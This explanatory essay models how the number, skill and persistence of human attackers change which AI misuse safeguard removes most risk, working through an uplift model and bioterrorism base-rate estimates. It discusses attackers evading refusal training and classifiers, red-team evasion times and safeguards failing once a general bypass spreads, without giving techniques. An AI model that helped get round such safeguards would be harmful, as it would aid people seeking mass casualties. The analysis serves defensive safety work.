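# How the Number and Skill of Attackers Change Which AI Safeguard Looks Best

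## What does it mean for one AI safeguard to overtake another?

A misuse safeguard is a measure an AI developer takes to keep people from using its system to cause harm. Developers can train a model to decline harmful requests, run separate software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, limit who may use a capability, or watch accounts for signs of trouble. Large developers do some of each, but money, staff and the patience of legitimate users are limited, so they still have to decide which safeguard to strengthen first. The right choice depends partly on how many attackers there are and how skilled they are. One safeguard may reduce risk more than another when the attackers are many amateurs, but less when they are a few professionals. If the attackers change in this way, the second safeguard overtakes the first, even though neither safeguard has changed.

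### Misuse risk and uplift

Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against the wishes of its developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misuse from accidents and from cases in which the AI system itself acts against its developer, because the remedies differ when the adversary is the user. An attacker is a person or group that tries to use an AI system to cause serious harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Much of this risk lies ahead, and Steph Guerra of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, said of AI in biology that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

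People built weapons and broke into computers before there was AI, so only part of the harm that attackers cause is down to the AI system. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises an amateur's chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and a professional's from 30% to 40%. The amateur's chance has grown tenfold and the professional's by only a third, which makes the amateur sound like the bigger problem. But the harm that AI adds depends on the difference, which is 0.9 percentage points for the amateur and 10 for the professional. If a success does equal damage in both cases, it takes about eleven such amateurs to add as much expected harm as one such professional. (The word has looser uses too. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude models,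 uplift means how much more harm an operation caused with AI than without it, in speed and scale as well as depth.)

A safeguard is judged by how much risk it removes, which is the expected harm when the AI system is unprotected minus the expected harm when the safeguard is in place. Harm that attackers would have caused without any AI is in both terms, so it cancels out. A safeguard can therefore remove at most the uplift, meaning the extra harm that AI makes possible, and it can't reduce the harm caused by an expert who needed no help.

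### Base rate, skill mix and persistence

The base rate is the number of attackers, or of attempts they make, in a year. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) count an attempt only when someone spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which excludes people who ask an alarming question and then stop. The base rate also changes over time. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the safety case work, expects the number of people trying to evade a system's safeguards to grow after release.

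The skill mix is the share of attackers who are novices versus experts. A novice has little or no training relevant to the field they want to misuse, and an expert has professional-level training in it, so a gifted programmer who turns to virology is a novice. Clymer and colleagues also limit their novice's budget to less than $30,000. An August 2026 RAND report, covered in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), uses six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group up to a state with AI and life-science research close to America's. Dividing attackers into only two groups misses differences in resources, such as between an expert with a salary and an expert backed by a national programme.

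Persistence is how much time an attacker will spend before giving up. Every safeguard has an evasion cost, the time or money an attacker must spend to get past it. A safeguard that can be beaten may still be worth having, because it stops attackers who give up before getting past it. Clymer and colleagues treat persistence as a distribution, since a few people will spend a year on something that most would drop after a month. Skill and persistence need not go together, so a safeguard that relies on delay may stop a half-hearted expert but miss an obsessive novice.

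### The four safeguards

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it refuses requests for help with something dangerous. In the usual method, as Shah and colleagues describe it, developers fine-tune the model on example refusals, or on pairs of responses with the harmless one labeled as better.

A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block the request or the reply. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper runs one classifier on every request and a second on the request and reply together, and both log what they block.

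Access controls are rules on who may use a model or a capability. They require users to prove their identity, be in a permitted country or belong to a vetted organisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run trusted-access programmes that vet users for advanced capabilities, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 article in The Irish Times.

Provider-side detection means monitoring accounts over time. The user may notice nothing until the provider suspends or bans the account or reports its owner to the authorities. Clymer and colleagues describe escalating responses in which repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer goes to the police. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the company's investigators as a safety net for harms that its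 automated checks miss. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody outside the company, and probably nobody inside it, knows how many it missed.

These four are listed separately but depend on one another. Detection relies on classifier logs. A ban achieves little if the banned person can open a new account that afternoon, so the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe checks identities. The checks make a new account hard to get and make trying to get one suspicious. Any percentage for "detection" therefore depends on an assumption about access controls.

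### A ranking that flips

In a hypothetical example, safeguard X stops 90% of the harm that novices would do with an AI system and 20% of the harm that experts would do. Safeguard Y stops 50% of the novices' harm and 70% of the experts'. If novices would cause 100 units of harm in a year and experts 10, X removes more harm, with 90 + 2 = 92 units against Y's 50 + 7 = 57. If novices would cause 10 units and experts 100, Y removes more, with 5 + 70 = 75 units against X's 9 + 20 = 29.

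| Harm from novices | Harm from experts | X removes | Y removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 92 | 57 |
| 125 | 100 | 132.5 | 132.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 29 | 75 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.9 | 7.5 |

The safeguards are the same in the first and third rows, but a different one comes out best because an assumption changed. This is called a rank reversal. The second row is the crossover point, where the two safeguards remove equal risk. If novices would cause harm N and experts would cause harm E, X removes 0.9N + 0.2E and Y removes 0.5N + 0.7E. X is therefore ahead when 0.4N is greater than 0.5E, that is, when novices would cause more than 1.25 times as much harm as experts. The percentages here are invented, but the same calculation works with measured ones.

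Which safeguard is better depends on how the harm is divided between amateurs and professionals, which can be very different from the number of attackers in each group. In the earlier example, an amateur gains 0.9 percentage points from AI and a professional gains 10. Amateurs then have to outnumber professionals by about fourteen to one before X becomes the better safeguard. At eleven to one, more than nine in ten attackers are amateurs but Y is still better, so knowing that most attackers are amateurs isn't enough to choose between the two.

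A reversal also requires each safeguard to be better against a different group. If Y stopped 95% of novice harm as well as 70% of expert harm, it would stop more harm at every mix of attackers, and the developer could ignore the mix and compare prices. Whether the skill mix matters therefore depends on how real safeguards perform against each group, and good numbers on that are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as a key challenge for policymakers, and adds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

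In the example, X stops 90% of novice harm, but that figure depends on how long the novices keep trying as well as on X itself. If they become more patient or share what they learn with one another, the figure falls even though X hasn't changed.

### Do refusals stop novices and detection stop experts?

People who build safeguards commonly distinguish refusal training and classifiers, which judge what a request contains, from access controls and detection. A novice tends to need the dangerous part spelled out, and so has to ask for it. An expert already knows most of it and asks for help with pieces of work that look like ordinary science, so the provider learns more from who the user is and what they do over weeks than from any single question.

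Anthropic takes roughly this position on biology. It built its biological classifier to keep novices from getting information on known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. When it investigated two researchers who were using Claude to redesign toxins and venom molecules, it found that the classifier had hardly interfered. It said this was by design, because the same work could lead to painkillers or poisons, and concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes. RAND's analysts take a similar view. According to ScholarPeer, they think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but that a state programme mostly can't be blocked and has to be deterred.

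But Anthropic's own cases don't all fit. In one, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals, plainly an expert's project. The classifiers confined the work to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical, so the classifiers took away most of an expert's uplift. In another, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days. Detection and access control failed there against the kind of user they are supposed to be good at stopping. Anthropic also chose these five cases from among users it caught, and it does not assert that the scientists involved meant any harm. The cases are some evidence of how safeguards affect skilled people, but much weaker evidence about attackers.

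A vetted programme that requires an institution and a research purpose would keep out nearly every novice, since novices have neither. If a developer put every dangerous capability behind such a programme, access controls might beat classifiers against both novices and skilled attackers, and there would be no reversal. Classifiers have a role because developers also sell general-purpose models to the public and can't interview everyone.

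The labels "novice" and "expert" may not stay useful. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's investigators say that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because lone operators now run campaigns that a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. If that is right, a provider will have trouble estimating the mix of attackers' skills from its own logs, and the two groups may respond to safeguards more similarly than the simple example assumes.

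### What the choice costs

An obvious reply is to use everything. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* makes the case for layering, on the grounds that each current technique is flawed and that several together protect much better. The arithmetic agrees, up to a point. If X and Y fail independently of each other, a developer that runs both stops 95% of novice harm and 76% of expert harm. But the ranking doesn't go away; it becomes a question about the next layer. With 100 units of harm from novices and 10 from experts, adding Y to X removes only another 10.6 units. With the mix reversed, adding Y removes another 56.5. (Independence is a generous assumption, since the person who gets past one safeguard may well be the person who gets past the next.)

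Each layer also has drawbacks, and much of the burden falls on legitimate users. Shah and colleagues point out that a developer who cared only about harmlessness could have the model refuse every request, which would make it perfectly safe but useless. Anthropic's Fable model does something milder. According to The Irish Times, it hands "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older model that the company considers safer in those fields, so a student revising for an exam can lose access to the best model, just as a would-be poisoner can. For access controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already have for dangerous material, but this would be of little use to scientists outside those companies. Detection requires investigators, and the provider must keep records of what its customers do.

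The base rate matters once we count the burden of running each safeguard. The last two rows of the table have the same mix of attackers at different scales, and Y does better in both, because multiplying every attacker by ten multiplies both columns by ten. The burden of running a safeguard doesn't scale that way. Suppose Y's burden exceeds X's by an amount that the developer values at 6 units of harm, counting both staff and frustrated customers. With 10 units of harm from novices and 100 from experts, Y removes 46 units more than X and is worth the extra burden. With 1 and 10, it removes only 4.6 more, so X is the better choice.

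False alarms are also a bigger problem when attackers are rare. If a service has ten million users, a hundred of them attackers, a safeguard that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate users will block about 100,000 innocent people. That is a thousand for every attacker, even if the safeguard catches all hundred. With a thousand attackers, it would block about a hundred innocent people for each one, which is still a serious drawback but easier to justify.

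## How is the risk removed by a safeguard calculated?

The percentages for safeguards X and Y were invented. Real ones would have to start from tests, which usually produce results like "our testers needed three days to get past the classifier". Clymer and colleagues offer a way to convert such results into percentages of harm. Their paper is an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it centers on a small mathematical model that they call the uplift model. The model is based on the idea that safeguards take up time that attackers could otherwise spend on the attack itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) presents this as one possible way to get from tests to risk estimates and expects other developers to adapt it.

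### What goes into the model

Clymer and colleagues apply the model to novices who try to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It has seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who estimates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Expected number of attempts in a year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| T | Time an attacker invests in an attempt, as a probability distribution | Experts on the threat |
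| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, with no AI assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unprotected AI assistant | The same experts, using tests of what the assistant can do |
| Q | Dangerous requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant | The same experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests | Testers who attack the safeguards |

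T is the persistence discussed in the previous section. Both success curves rise with time because a novice who has worked for a year is more likely to succeed than one who has worked for a month. The gap between the curves is the uplift from the unprotected assistant.

E(r) is the only input that depends on the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of getting past such safeguards and also runs a public bounty. Both groups work through a set of requests that stand in for what a real attacker would need to ask, and the developer records how much time they have spent by the first answer, the tenth and so on. Several details lower the measured times, which makes the risk estimate more cautious. Testers may start with whichever requests look easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. Contractors earn a bonus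 for raising the estimated risk and own no shares in the developer, so they gain nothing from a smooth launch.

### The four equations

Equation 1 defines the uplift that remains once the safeguards are on:

U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

R(pre) is the expected harm in a year if the developer releases the assistant without safeguards, R(post) is the expected harm if it releases the assistant with them, and R(none) is the expected harm if it releases no assistant. The risk removed by a safeguard is R(pre) − R(post). The remaining uplift, U(post) = R(post) − R(none), is the harm that the assistant still adds. These two quantities sum to R(pre) − R(none), which is the same for every safeguard. The safeguard that removes the most risk therefore also leaves the least uplift, and a developer can rank safeguards by either quantity.

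Equation 3 gives the risk with safeguards in place:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The function f(t) describes how common each level of persistence is among attackers. The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by f(t), across all attackers, from those who quit after a few weeks to those who carry on for years. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying that by D gives the expected harm.

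Equation 2 should be the same calculation for a world without the assistant, so it should contain p_none. Clymer and colleagues print this instead:

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

This is almost certainly a misprint. The paper defines p_none as the no-AI curve but uses it in none of the four equations. As printed, equation 2 would give an assistant with no safeguards an uplift of zero, and any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the uplift negative. Every assistant, however dangerous, would then pass a test requiring its uplift to stay below some threshold. With p_none in equation 2, the model does what the surrounding text describes.

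Equation 4 is where the safeguard comes in:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests per hour needs r/Q hours to make r requests. Evading the safeguard adds E(r) hours. Under Equation 4, an attacker facing the safeguard has the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) hours as an attacker without it has after r/Q hours. For instance, if ten requests take 40 hours of work and evasion takes another 40, the chance of success after 80 hours with the safeguard equals the chance after 40 hours without it.

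Equation 4 is written as if E(r) were a single number, but it is a random variable, since some attackers get past a safeguard faster than others. Using its average can give the wrong answer. Suppose a job takes 40 hours and the attacker will spend 60. A safeguard that delays everyone by 40 hours always stops this attacker. If it instead delays half of attackers by 80 hours and the other half not at all, the average delay is still 40 hours, but the attacker succeeds half the time. The calculation should therefore run separately for each possible delay and then average the results.

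The other complication arises with very strong safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would have without safeguards, and just take longer. If the delay is long enough, equation 4 gives the attacker a lower chance of success than someone working without AI. A real attacker would stop using the assistant and work without it, so p_post shouldn't fall below p_none. Without that floor, the calculated reduction in risk could exceed the risk the AI system added.

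### Why the number of attackers cancels out

Subtracting one risk from the other gives the risk that a safeguard removes:

R(pre) − R(post) = a × D × ∫ [p_pre(t) − p_post(t)] f(t) dt

The number of attempts and the damage per success both multiply the integral. If there is only one type of attacker, ten times as many attackers means every safeguard removes ten times as much risk, so the base rate can't change which safeguard removes more. It can still change whether the better safeguard is worth its extra burden.

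This holds only within a single type of attacker. If novices and experts have different success curves and different evasion times, each group needs its own integral, multiplied by its own a and D. The ratio between the groups then affects the answer, as it did for X and Y.

Changing how long attackers persist can change the ranking of safeguards, even if the attackers' number and skill stay the same. This is because the persistence term, f(t), is inside the integral with the term that describes the safeguard.

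### A one-time barrier and a per-request toll

Suppose a one-time barrier takes an attacker 40 hours to get past, while a per-request toll takes one hour for every request. In the model's notation, E(r) is 40 for the barrier and r for the toll, so the two take equal time at 40 requests. The barrier is the bigger obstacle for an attacker who needs 10 requests (40 hours against 10), and the toll is the bigger obstacle for one who needs 500 (500 hours against 40).

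Converting hours to risk requires the other inputs, which are also invented here. Suppose a novice makes two requests in an eight-hour working day, or one request per four hours of work. The table shows how many requests attackers make before they give up.

| Hours the attacker will spend | No safeguard | One-time barrier | Per-request toll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 (three weeks' work) | 30 | 20 | 24 |
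| 200 (five weeks' work) | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2,000 (about a year's work) | 500 | 490 | 400 |

The barrier takes 40 hours from every attacker. That is a third of the time of someone who gives up after three weeks, but a very small share for someone who keeps going for a year. The toll takes a fifth of every attacker's time. On a graph, the barrier shifts the success curve 40 hours to the right, while the toll stretches it horizontally by a quarter.

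Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year, and that with the unprotected assistant every 200 hours of work adds one percentage point to the chance of success. With no assistant, the same 200 hours adds a tenth of a point. Real success curves wouldn't be straight lines, but a straight line lets us add up hours instead of doing an integral.

If 90 of the novices will each spend 120 hours and the other 10 will each spend 2,000, they will spend 30,800 hours in total. That gives 1.54 expected successes a year with the unprotected assistant and about 0.15 with no AI. The barrier takes away 4,000 of those hours, which removes 0.20 expected successes. The toll takes away a fifth of the hours, 6,160, which removes 0.31. The toll therefore removes more risk, even though the barrier takes more hours from 90 of the 100 attackers.

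If only 2 of the 100 attackers will spend 2,000 hours, the total is 15,760 hours. The barrier still removes 0.20 successes but the toll removes 0.16, so the barrier is better. The ranking switches between four and five such attackers in every hundred, even if the total number of attackers and their skill stay the same. I doubt anyone could estimate the share of attackers who would persist for a year precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 4%.

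The risk removed also depends on the shape of the success curve. Suppose an attack is impossible until the attacker has all ten answers it requires, which takes 40 hours without a safeguard. The barrier raises the time to 80 hours and the toll raises it to 50, so the barrier stops everyone who would quit between 40 and 80 hours, while the toll stops only those who would quit between 40 and 50. If the attack requires 500 answers, it takes 2,000 hours without a safeguard, 2,040 with the barrier and 2,500 with the toll. In both cases, a safeguard removes risk only if some attackers would persist long enough to succeed without it but not long enough to succeed with it.

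### Which kind of cost do real safeguards impose?

Whether an attacker spends time evading a safeguard once or repeatedly depends largely on how widely the method of evasion works. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around its cybersecurity safeguards includes breadth, the number of different tasks one method works on. An attacker with a method that works on everything spends the time only once, while an attacker whose method works on a single task has to start again for the next. The scale also rates how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public method gets the top score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. In the model, E(r) might be close to zero for someone who finds a published method and months for someone who has to discover one, so the average is a poor guide.

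AISI has measured a one-time delay of this kind in real systems. It tested two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and found a 40-fold increase in the time experts needed to find a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is a big improvement, but several hours is a small part of an attempt that lasts for weeks. If each of the 100 novices in the example lost seven hours once, together they would lose 700 of their 30,800 hours, and the safeguard would remove about 2% of the risk. Novices would probably need longer than AISI's experts, unless someone had already published a method.

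Patching can force attackers to get past a safeguard repeatedly instead of once. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that looks for successful evasions and trains the system against them every 24 hours. If this always works, attackers face the 40-hour barrier again after each day's two requests. An attacker with 120 hours then gets 4 answers instead of 20, and one with 2,000 hours gets 82 instead of 490. With 90 short-term attackers and 10 long-term ones, the barrier now removes about 1.3 of the 1.54 expected successes, compared with 0.20 without patching. These figures overstate the benefit of patching, since they assume that the developer notices every evasion and that finding the next one is as hard as finding the last. But they suggest that a developer could gain more from patching evasions quickly than from making the first one harder to find.

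Bans similarly enter the model as the time an attacker needs to regain access. The developer measures this in a separate test, and experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. Counting bans only as lost time probably undervalues detection. If a provider's report leads the police to the attacker, the attempt is over, and a number of hours in E(r) can't represent that.

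### What happens if a safeguard suddenly fails?

The calculation so far assumes that the safeguards keep working as well as they did in testing. Clymer and colleagues also simulate a case in which a general method of evading the safeguards becomes available one day and they stop working altogether.

Simulated novices begin their attempts at random dates. Each one's chance of success rises along the protected curve until the safeguard fails. The attacker then moves to the point on the unprotected curve with the same chance of success and continues at the unprotected pace. For example, someone 100 hours into an attempt against the per-request toll would have made as much progress as an unprotected attacker makes in 80 hours, so they would continue from hour 80 of the unprotected curve.

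In the run that Clymer and colleagues show, risk climbs quickly after the failure and levels off at a higher value. It takes three months to pass the developer's threshold for acceptable risk because attempts are slow. Most people who are partway through an attempt on the day of the failure still have a lot of work to do, however freely the assistant now answers.

The developer in the paper promises to bring risk back down within one month of detecting a problem. It could patch the vulnerability, or restrict access if patching fails. The three-month lag is the reason given for thinking a month is fast enough. In this part of the model, patching and access restrictions are valuable because they are fast, and they don't have to stop every attacker on the first day. But the developer does have to know that something has gone wrong, so it keeps paying testers to attack the safeguards after release.

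The three months come from example settings, and the paper acknowledges that the one-month promise is arbitrary. If an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too slow. The paper also assumes that news of the failure doesn't attract new attackers or make existing ones start sooner, either of which would shorten the lag. The published pseudo-code counts an attacker's progress before the failure twice. If the program behind the plot did the same, it overstated the risk after the failure, and the lag should be longer.

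### What the model leaves out

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative by erring towards overstating the risk. They also warn against being too conservative, since a model that always signals danger would burden developers needlessly.

For comparing safeguards, the model's biggest limitation is that it covers only novices with less than $30,000. Modeling experts would require different success curves, request rates and evasion times, so the model can't show that one safeguard is better against novices and another against experts until someone runs it for both. Giving the testers more money wouldn't be enough. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that tests with trivial budgets may systematically underestimate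 well-funded adversaries, and that short tests may do the same because participants spend the first part learning their way around.

Assuming that attempts are independent doesn't by itself distort the average, because expected successes add up in the same way whether or not attempts are linked. Links between attempts do change the chance of a very bad year, when several succeed together. If attackers share methods, the average also rises, because one person's discovery reduces everyone's evasion time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that simple ways of combining the arguments in a quantitative safety case often treat them as independent when they aren't.

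The most doubtful assumption is that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs. AI might also tempt more people to try, or make a successful attack more damaging. Murray and colleagues model four factors (attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage), and the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), found that AI raised risk through all of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a six-parameter model in which AI raises the share of some groups who would try as well as the share who could succeed. If a safeguard deters people from trying, it lowers a, so a no longer cancels out of the comparison.

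Time is also a poor measure when the AI system does the attacker's work. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. An attacker with a tool like that needs few requests and little patience. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, which are also the harms that slowing down each request does least to prevent.

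Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success, the harm per success, and a single multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model. It is less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. On their central guesses, a developer whose model can carry out network attacks from start to finish would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

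Anterola and colleagues' method can cover more attackers and can account for AI increasing the number of attacks, but they chose the multiplier by judgment. They say their evidence is weakest on how much each kind of release reduces harm, which is what the multiplier represents. In the uplift model, testers measure the equivalent quantity in hours, which is more work but requires less guessing.

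## How many people would try to misuse an AI system for mass harm?

The uplift model takes the number of attempts per year as an input, which Clymer and colleagues leave to experts on the threat to estimate. Nobody has yet caused an epidemic on purpose, so experts on biological attacks have to reason from people who did something similar or who say they would like to cause one. Cybercrime incidents are plentiful, but it is hard to work out how many people are behind them.

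### An estimate for biology

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, estimates the number of attackers for one narrow scenario. An individual or a group of up to five people, not directed by a terrorist organisation or state, builds a virus that spreads between people and kills more than 10,000 within three years. The scenario excludes state programmes, larger groups, and pathogens such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to help them.

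His model multiplies six quantities:

Expected deaths in a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of training and the money to buy the equipment. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, where Righetti defines trying as putting in at least a month of effort. E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic (he uses 20%), and D is the number of deaths if it does (2.5 million).

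He estimates A, L, O and R separately for three groups. Multiplying A by R gives the number of people who would start an attempt in a year, including those with no chance of finishing.

| Group | People with the means (90% interval) | Would try, per million people per year (90% interval) | Would-be attackers per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 (40,000 to 400,000) | 0.3 (0.03 to 3) | 0.045 |
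| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | 20 million (10 to 40 million) | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million (100 to 400 million) | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.3) | 2 |

On these central figures, between two and three people in the world start such an attempt each year, and a biology PhD does so about once every 22 years. PhDs are less than 2% of would-be attackers, but they account for about 70% of the risk in Righetti's baseline, which assumes no AI help, because a far larger share of them than of other attackers could make the virus.

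The group sizes are the firmer half of the estimate. For PhDs, Righetti starts with the 2,600 people who earn a wet-lab biology doctorate in the United States each year. He multiplies by 16 to cover those of working age with relevant skills, keeps the 60% who could afford equipment costing $10,000 to $100,000, and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000, which he raises to 150,000 after checking it against private sources. He could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but the intent rates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. (The interval for "others" is the same as the one for STEM graduates, although the central rate is a third as high. It looks like a copying error.)

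Righetti counts an attempt only after a month of effort, while Clymer and colleagues count one after two weeks. If people drop out in the first month at the rate he estimates for later months, using the two-week threshold would roughly double his count.

Even doubled, the estimated number of attackers is tiny compared with the number of people who use AI systems. If all the would-be attackers in Righetti's estimate used the service with ten million users from the earlier example, a safeguard that wrongly blocked 1% of users would block almost 40,000 innocent people for each attacker.

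### Where the intent rates come from

Righetti can't observe how many people want to cause an epidemic, so he looks at related groups that someone has counted.

The closest precedents are people who tried to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which someone outside a government pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. At least half of the attackers whose education is on record had a degree. Righetti takes half of the 13 cases and divides by 21 million people over 30 years, which gives about one attempt per 100 million people per year, or 0.01 per million. A colleague, Rose Hadshar, instead asked which past attackers would plausibly have chosen a pandemic agent if the biology had been easy enough. Her count is equivalent to about 2.5 cases between 1970 and 2024, or one per 450 million people per year. The only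 strong case on her list is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Righetti's definition of a lone attacker excludes the group.

Other kinds of violence give larger samples. The United States had 845 mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, or one per 12 million adults per year. If we count only the 158 public ones, the rate is one per 66 million. Six commercial pilots attempted murder-suicide in flight between 1970 and 2024, about one per 3 million pilots per year. Righetti expects epidemic terrorism to be more than ten times rarer than any of these, so he uses their rates as upper bounds. He thinks plots to assassinate a US president are a closer match.

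A third method starts from beliefs. Righetti estimates that 0.05% to 0.5% of American adults hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist views that could, in an extreme form, justify an epidemic. He gets this by comparing the size of their online communities with that of mainstream movements that pollsters have measured. He then assumes that 2% to 8% of these adults endorse the extreme form, that between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 of those act violently in a given year, and that 10% to 50% of the violent ones would choose a pathogen. The median result is one attempt by an American adult every ten years, with a range from about seven months to 180 years. Many people in these online communities are joking, which inflates the estimate. But the method misses attackers who have no ideology or adopted one afterwards, and Righetti thinks the estimate is too low on balance.

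Finally, Righetti uses a survey of 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Their answers implied that about 1 in 100,000 biology PhDs and 1 in 10 million non-experts would try to cause an epidemic each year. The PhD rate is over thirty times Righetti's own estimate and would mean one or two attempts by trained biologists every year. Two respondents' answers implied a rate of 1 in 1,000. Righetti suspects that some people misread the question, so he treats the survey as an upper limit.

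The report gives two different rates for assassination plots. The main text gives 32 per 400 million people per year, or about 0.1 per million, while the appendix uses the same 32 plots and gets 1 per 400 million. The appendix is right, because about 175 million adults over nearly eighty years is roughly 14 billion person-years, or one plot per 430 million. The main text's rate is therefore about thirty times too high. The rate the report adopts for STEM graduates, 0.03 per million, is about midway on a logarithmic scale between the 0.01 from weapons cases and the mistaken 0.1. Righetti doesn't say he took a midpoint, but if he did, the corrected rate would be about 0.005 per million.

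The appendix ends with an even lower rate, 1 in a billion per year (0.001 per million). For 20 million STEM graduates, that is one attempt every 50 years (the appendix says 25, which is another slip). The corrected midpoint gives one every ten years, and the main-text rate gives one every 20 months. All three rates come from the same evidence. The main-text rate is also about twice the American rate of public mass shootings, which is hard to reconcile with Righetti's view that epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the shooting rate counts only attacks that took place, while his rate includes people who work on a virus for a month and give up.

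Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates mostly agreed with his. But they had read a draft that explained his reasoning, so their estimates weren't independent of his. The median superforecaster put the rate for STEM graduates about three times higher than he did, and some reviewers gave ranges that didn't overlap.

### Foiled plots, waves and the prospect of success

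Researchers can count only the weapons cases and assassination plots that someone recorded. Police may stop a plot quietly, or the plotter may lose interest, and US law doesn't require local agencies to report every ideological crime they prevent. Ricin, a poison made from castor beans, gives an idea of how many cases go unrecorded. There have been about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times as many. If people who want to cause an epidemic go unrecorded as often, the appendix's rate of 1 in a billion becomes about 0.03 per million, the same as the rate in the main text. So the higher rate may be about right even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. But the experts' ricin figure is an impression from interviews, and ricin is much easier to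 make than a virus, so it may attract many more people who never get far.

Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and about half of the attackers had no connection to a group. A forecast for the 2010s based on the average of earlier decades would have been badly wrong. News coverage may inspire imitators, as some studies suggest happens with suicides and public shootings, so a single well-publicised attempt with a virus could raise the rate of attempts for years. Yet COVID-19, the most heavily covered outbreak in living memory, doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

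The problem that matters most for AI is that intent may depend on the chance of success. Someone probably won't attempt a year-long project that they expect to have a 1% chance of working, but the same person might go ahead if it took three months and had a 20% chance. Historical rates come from a period when almost everyone without advanced training would have failed, and presumably many of them knew it.

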